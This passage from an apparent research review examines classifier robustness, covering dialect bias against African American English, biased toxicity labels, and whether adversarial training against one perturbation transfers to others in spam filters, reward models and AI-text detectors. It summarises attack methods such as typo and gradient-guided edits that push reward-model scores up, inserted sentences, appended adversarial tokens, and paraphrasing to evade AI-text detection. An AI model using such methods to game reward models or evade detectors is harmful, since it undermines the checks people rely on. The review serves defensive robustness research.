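In *DiaLLM* (July 2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues tested newer models. They continued pretraining three small open models on about 20 million tokens of text and speech from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then instruction-tuned the models in the usual way, without any dialect text. The table shows average scores on GLUE and on VALUE's AAE version of it before and after both steps.

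| Model | GLUE, before | AAE, before | GLUE, after | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

Before the extra training, the models scored 10 to 12 points lower on AAE than on standard English, a much larger gap than RoBERTa's. Some of the gap may not be due to dialect, because VALUE leaves out some of GLUE's tasks and the two averages therefore cover different sets of tasks. After the training, Qwen scored higher on AAE than on standard English, which would be strange if the two tests differed only in dialect.

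The training clearly helped only Qwen, and the dialect text may not have been the reason. Only the first step used dialect text, and after it all three models scored 4 to 11 points lower on AAE. Qwen's improvement came with the instruction training. Painter and colleagues did not test instruction training alone, so it might have produced the same gain by itself.

On BESSTIE, a sentiment test in British, Indian and Australian English, the same two steps raised Qwen's score from 86.1 to 90.2 but lowered Llama's from 87.1 to 84.7 and Gemma's from 85.2 to 82.5. These results show at most that extra text from many varieties can accompany an improvement in one model and a decline in another.

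### Toxicity: when the labels are the problem

Every method so far assumes that the original label is correct. In toxicity detection, that assumption often fails for AAE.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of crowd-labelled tweets. In both, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection, using a type of network older than BERT. Among tweets labelled "none", the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (the kind typical of areas with mostly white residents). The second marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

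Accuracy hides this problem. The first classifier was 94.3% accurate on AAE tweets and 87.5% accurate on white-aligned tweets, so by that measure it worked better for AAE. More than three-quarters of the tweets in the collection are labeled "offensive", and the share is even higher for AAE tweets. The test set has so few harmless AAE tweets that misclassifying nearly half of them barely lowers accuracy.

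Some of the labels seem to reflect a lack of information about the writer. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Without any information about dialect, 42.5% of the workers' answers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone. When the instructions named the tweet's likely dialect and explained that it suggested the author's race, the figure fell to 33.1%. The workers may partly have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white, so neither figure reliably measures how many tweets are offensive. But the labels are unstable if information about the writer can shift them by 9 points. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a related finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

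Adversarial training on such labels makes the classifier worse. Suppose an annotator has marked the harmless tweet "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive. Adversarial training would find a variant that the classifier labels harmless, then train the classifier to label it offensive too. The classifier would then score better on a test labeled by the same annotators. In Sap and colleagues' example, Google's Perspective tool gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, compared with less than 10% for "I saw him yesterday".

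AAE generated by rules might help here where ordinary AAE data cannot. A developer could take harmless posts in standard English, rewrite their grammar with VALUE's rules and keep the label "not offensive". The classifier would then train on AAE grammar with labels from annotators who were not reacting to the dialect. Ziems and colleagues tested their rules only on GLUE, so it is not known whether this would work.

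Dialect training would help less if the cause is vocabulary rather than grammar, as most of the evidence suggests. A 2022 study of hate speech classifiers by Harris, Halevy and colleagues compared the roles of grammar and vocabulary. Lin and colleagues cite it as tracing the false alarms to word choice. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on five collections of tweets all flagged African American English more often than standard English. Among tweets with the same keywords, the difference shrank in most cases but did not disappear. Something besides those keywords must therefore contribute, whether grammar, other words or subject matter.

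Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews, controlling for parts of speech, types of word and meaning. Most of the tools still rated African American English (AAE) expressions more negatively in most settings.

Studies of tweets have trouble separating grammar from vocabulary because of how they identify AAE. Sap and colleagues used a detector that looks for words typical of AAE or white-aligned tweets, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses the same one. The detector could easily miss a tweet with AAE grammar but ordinary vocabulary. The use of "ass" as part of a pronoun also involves both grammar and vocabulary, since the construction contains a word that many classifiers treat as offensive.

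Two remedies are meant to separate dialect from offence inside the classifier. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) train the classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing signals of AAE. They call this "adversarial training", but it does not involve searching for harmful changes to a text, as the method above does. Their approach substantially reduced false alarms on AAE and had little effect on hate speech detection.

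In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) train an encoder to recognise African American English (AAE) as a side task, so that it can learn which features belong to the dialect and which make a text offensive. This made performance on AAE and other texts more equal. However, they measure performance against the annotators' labels, so a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes about AAE texts can still score equally well on both groups. Detecting those mistakes requires new labels from people who know the dialect.

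## Does training on one kind of variation protect against another?

Training on one kind of variation usually protects a classifier against similar kinds, but the protection against different kinds is partial and hard to predict. In the clearest recent test, a spam filter trained on inserted letters and invisible characters handled other typos well but missed a fifth of the spam written with look-alike characters.

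### How a held-out test works

A held-out perturbation is one that researchers use in testing but leave out of training. A good test compares three versions of the same classifier on it. The base version is trained on no perturbed data, the partial version on other perturbations, and the full version on those plus the held-out one.

The simplest measure is the shortfall, the full version's score minus the partial version's. A shortfall can be small because the training carried over, or because there was little to gain in the first place. Dividing what the partial version gained by what it could have gained separates the two:

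$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{A_{\text{partial}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If the base, partial and full versions score 95%, 96% and 97%, the partial version is only one point below the full version, but only half of the possible gain carried over. If they score 40%, 80% and 100%, the partial version is 20 points below, although two-thirds of the gain carried over.

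The result also depends on how many kinds of variation the researchers hold out of training. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a test in which a detector of machine-written text gets examples of every attack except one. A test is harder when the classifier trains on only one or two perturbations and the rest are held out.

Early studies of typos found that training on one kind of noise protects better against similar kinds. In *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition* (2019), a spelling-repair network trained on a single type of noise did well on similar types and much worse on very different ones. Training can also protect in only one direction. Belinkov and Bisk found in 2017 that translation systems trained on completely scrambled words could also handle words with two letters swapped, but training on swaps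 did not prepare them for scrambling. Scrambling covers swaps because a swap is one possible result of a scramble.

Training on a mixture of variations gave the best average result in both of those studies, but mixing doesn't always help. In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021), which deals with errors from scanned documents, simply merging three sources of artificial noise worked no better than using one.

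### Spam filters in use

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) first tested filters that people use, then trained their own. They sent messages to three phone apps from a newly registered SIM card, so that the sender's reputation could not influence the result. They also submitted messages to three online services designed for email or general text.

Even on unaltered messages, the filters made many mistakes. The best app, Mezo, missed 8% of the spam and flagged 4% of the legitimate messages. The other two apps, SMS Shield and VeroSMS, missed 27% and 24% of the spam. Of the services, SpamHunter missed 85% and OOPSpam 69%. Plino missed 17%, but it flagged 65% of the legitimate messages.

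Salman and colleagues then altered spam in several ways and sent it to the apps. The next table shows what percentage of it each app caught.

| App | Unaltered spam | Inserted, deleted or swapped letters | Extra spaces | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6 | 59–65 | 47.3 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield | 78.5 | 60–67 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS | 79.3 | 58–70 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

Mezo's lead disappeared when the spam contained typos. The paper calls all the systems it tested vulnerable to such changes, but it doesn't report how the online services performed on altered messages.

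### Training on two changes, testing on seven

For the held-out test, the researchers used a small BERT with 29 million parameters. They trained the partial version on ordinary messages plus copies of 10% of the training spam, altered with either inserted letters or invisible characters. They trained the full version on all nine kinds of change. The table gives the percentage of altered spam that each version caught, for the seven kinds of change that the partial version was not trained on.

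| Held-out change | Base | Partial | Full | Shortfall (points) | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 92% |
| Letter replaced by a symbol | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 | 111% |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 | 118% |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 | 66% |
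| Look-alike characters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 | 66% |

"Reordering" here refers to hidden control characters that change the direction in which a phone displays text, not to changes in word order. These characters were lost when the text was sent, so they are not a practical threat to the apps.

Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training transfers almost completely within a family of changes, with shortfalls of at most 2.3 points, but leaves a large gap on look-alike characters. They say this gap arises because typos rearrange or replace ordinary letters, whereas a look-alike is a different character to the computer that looks the same to a reader.

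The contrast is less sharp when measured by the shares in the last column. Ordinary BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam in the first five rows, so the shortfall there could hardly have been large. That fits Zhang and colleagues' 2021 finding that augmentation helps more with perturbations to which a model is more sensitive. On look-alike characters, partial training achieved two-thirds of the possible gain, more than it did for extra spaces. That is still not enough for a spam filter, because the partial version missed 20.3% of the look-alike spam, while the full version missed 0.5%.

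The small differences in the table mean little. The test set had about 300 messages, so a 0.3-point shortfall is one message. The researchers also reused altered messages made before retraining, and the A2T experiments showed how much such saved attacks can overstate robustness. The paper is inconsistent about the source of the full version's altered training messages, giving it as the training set in one place and the test set in another. If they came from the test set, the full version's scores are too high and the shortfalls are exaggerated.

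A bigger concern is that only spam was altered, in both training and testing. A classifier could therefore learn to treat odd characters as a sign of spam without learning to recognize the words they disguise. It would appear to transfer very well, because that rule works for almost any visible alteration, but it would also flag badly typed legitimate messages. The full version flagged only 0.8% of legitimate messages, up from 0.3% for ordinary BERT, but those messages were unaltered.

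*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill, 2026) raises the same objection to tests of AI-text detectors. Most of these tests alter only the machine-written texts, although people routinely reformat their own writing and run it through grammar correction. Shill applied each change to both kinds of text and found that some reported gains under attack were not real.

### Letting any of three filters raise the alarm

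Salman and colleagues combined the partial BERT with two older kinds of classifier, fastText and an LSTM, to catch changes the models had not been trained on. The three split text differently, so a change that fools one may not fool the others. The combination marks a message as spam if any of the three does.

When a vote from any one of the three classifiers was enough to flag a message, the combination caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alike characters, compared with 79.7% for the partial BERT alone. It would have caught about 96% if the classifiers had made their mistakes independently, so their weaknesses overlap to some extent. Requiring two votes lowered the detection rate to 48.6%.

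But the combination also raises more false alarms, because a legitimate message has to pass all three filters. It flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, against 0.8% for the fully trained BERT. If 50 of every 1,000 messages were spam, the fully trained BERT would flag about 8 legitimate messages and the combination about 28, more than a third of everything it flagged. Combinations of five or seven classifiers flagged over 11% of legitimate messages, or more than 100 in this example.

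The fully trained BERT also caught 99.5% of the look-alike spam, so when developers already know about a change, adding it to the training data works better than adding classifiers. Salman and colleagues recommend the larger combinations of classifiers only for channels with a lot of advertising, where losing a legitimate message does little harm. For bank alerts and login codes, they suggest using at most three classifiers or requiring more votes.

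### Which training helps against which attack?

Tamber and colleagues compared more kinds of training on their text-scoring models. Three of the four attacks on reward models edit a bad answer step by step until it outscores a good one. One makes random typos and shuffles words, another uses the gradient to choose word swaps, and the third uses word swaps proposed by a language model. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

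Most attacks eventually succeeded because they were allowed up to 512 edits, so the number of edits needed is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average number needed, counting each failure as 512. Higher numbers mean a more robust model, except in the last column, which shows how often an inserted sentence raised the score.

| Training | Typos and shuffles | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds |
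|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Typos and shuffles | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Shifted word vectors | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training on typos nearly doubled the number of gradient-guided swaps an attacker needed, and training on those swaps more than doubled the number of typos needed. Both attacks turn an answer into broken text, which may be why training on one helps against the other. Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the attack that inserts them.

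Transfer between the same two changes also depended on the kind of model. In reward models, training on inserted sentences gave useful protection against typos, raising the number of edits from 98 to 163. In rerankers, which sort search results, the same training lowered it from 122 to 112. Training rerankers on typos slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

### Why paraphrase training did so little

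Paraphrase training was the weakest method for reward models, raising the number of edits an attack needed by a quarter to a third. It made almost no difference for models that search a collection by comparing vectors, and it made rerankers slightly easier to attack with typos and gradient-guided swaps. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrases out of their combined training.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to paraphrase training. None of the attacks was a paraphrase, so this training could help only by transferring to other kinds of change, whereas three of the other methods trained on a change that was also used as an attack. Language-model swaps are a fairer test because none of the methods trained on them, and paraphrase training still helped reward models least there.

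Two features of the training method are likely reasons for this, though the researchers tested neither. First, a language model wrote the paraphrases, so they were fluent, whereas the attacks produced long stretches of nonsense. Learning to give two well-formed sentences the same score teaches little about how to score a damaged one. Second, the training penalised any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, whether the score rose or fell. Training on typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences penalised only increases, which are what the attacker wants.

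### Paraphrasing once and paraphrasing twice

Training on paraphrases looks far better when the test also consists of paraphrases. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort texts into four classes: written by a person, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI, and written entirely by AI. They ran the texts in the last three classes through DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, and kept the original labels.

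Some detectors were trained on texts that DIPPER had paraphrased once, and others also on texts it had paraphrased twice. The researchers also tested the detectors on texts paraphrased by a different model, GPT-5.1. The table shows accuracy in percent on news articles, with GPT-4o as the AI editor or writer. The published scores combine paraphrased texts with their originals. The two middle columns separate them, using the published accuracies and the test-set sizes they imply (359, 629 and 899 texts).

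| Training | Unaltered | Paraphrased once | Paraphrased twice | GPT-5.1 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts only | 98.1 | 49 | 42 | 62.1 |
| With single paraphrases | 98.6 | 90 | 90 | 86.9 |
| With single and double paraphrases | 96.4 | 91 | 89 | 87.2 |

Detectors trained on single paraphrases did just as well on double paraphrases, and training on double paraphrases added nothing, so the whole gain transferred by the measure above.

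But a double paraphrase is hardly a different kind of change, since the same program made it with the same settings. DIPPER also leaves traces in the text. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the detector's internal vectors, texts from DIPPER formed separate clusters from those that came straight from GPT-4o. Because only AI-edited or AI-written texts went through DIPPER, the problem of altering only half the data recurs, and a detector can learn to recognise these traces and reliably rule out the human class.

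GPT-5.1 is the real held-out test, and results on it vary widely. Its column includes unparaphrased human texts, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the middle columns. Training on single paraphrases raised accuracy on news by 25 points when GPT-4o was the AI editor or writer and by 32 points when it was Claude Sonnet 4. On five-sentence stories, the gains were only 2 and 7.5 points, respectively. On introductions to scientific papers, accuracy rose by 23 points for Claude's texts but fell by 12 for GPT-4o's.

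That fall does not show that paraphrase training is harmful in general, because the training may simply have gone badly. The same detector's accuracy on unaltered introductions also dropped by 12 points, from 72.9% to 60.8%, and the researchers had only 204 human-written introductions. Still, a developer who had tested only on DIPPER's double paraphrases of news would have expected much better results on the stories than the researchers found.

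These results are compatible with those of Tamber and colleagues. Training on paraphrases can help against other paraphrases, especially ones similar to those in training, but it does little against typos and nonsense.

*destroR* (2025) makes a similar comparison for sentiment classification in Bangla, using five encoder models trained on paraphrases, on back-translations, or on all its attack types. The trained models were then attacked in five ways. Training on all attack types was best or tied for best each time. Paraphrase attacks, for instance, succeeded 14.1% of the time after training on all types, compared with 16.4% after training on paraphrases alone and 15.4% after training on back-translations.

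The paper presents this as evidence that training on one attack also protects against others, but the results can't show that without scores for the same models without adversarial training. The three versions may have scored alike because protection transferred, or because none of the training made the models much more robust. Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points could be chance.

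### Does a larger model transfer better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters as classifiers. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews and judging whether a chatbot's reply was harmless. Their main attack searches for ten tokens, usually meaningless, that change the classifier's label when added to the end of the text.

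Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. In the Pythia family, the attack succeeded on nearly all film reviews against the smallest model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model than against a 124-million-parameter one. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

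The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round takes more computation in a larger model.

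Howe and colleagues ran three kinds of held-out test:

- **A weaker search.** Training against the main attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one that adds text in the same place.
- **A stronger search.** After training on random tokens, the main attack's success rate against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%. Larger models gained little.
- **A different position.** When the added text came 90% of the way through a message instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones much less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

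The last result came from the same search with only the position of the added text changed, so the classifiers had probably learned, at least in part, to discount strange text near the end.

The attacks leave every original word in place and add something that a classifier can learn to ignore. That strategy doesn't work against grammatical variation, which limits how far the study's results apply to it. In "The waiters always brings the wrong order", the error is part of the sentence, and a passive rewording changes the whole sentence. Larger models could plausibly also need fewer examples to learn about wrong verb endings or dialect grammar, but these experiments don't test that. The finding that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness is easier to extend to grammatical variation, since larger models were not always more robust to typos either.

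### From typos to grammar and dialect

There is much less evidence on transfer to grammar, and most of it concerns transfer from one kind of grammatical variation to another. Training BERT on wrong word endings seemed to protect it less on unfamiliar kinds of writing, though one of the two scores compared is doubtful. Training on swapped subjects and objects helped with relative clauses but barely with passives.

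*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) comes closest to testing whether artificial noise prepares a model for dialect. The study continued pretraining language models on perturbed text in three languages, then tested them on dialects without training on any dialect text. The perturbations included random character changes, changes based on how words sound, and changes to whole tokens. Results on dialect improved in 43 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks, and the models largely kept their performance on the standard varieties.

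Such consistency is encouraging, but a count of improvements doesn't show how large they are. Dialect writing often differs from the standard in spelling as well as grammar, and training on character noise could help with the spelling alone. Character changes brought the model's internal vectors for standard and dialect text closer together, as one would expect if the model had become less sensitive to unfamiliar spellings. A model could gain a great deal from this kind of training and still misread the grammar of an AAE sentence such as "The waiters be bringing the wrong order", which contains only standard spellings.
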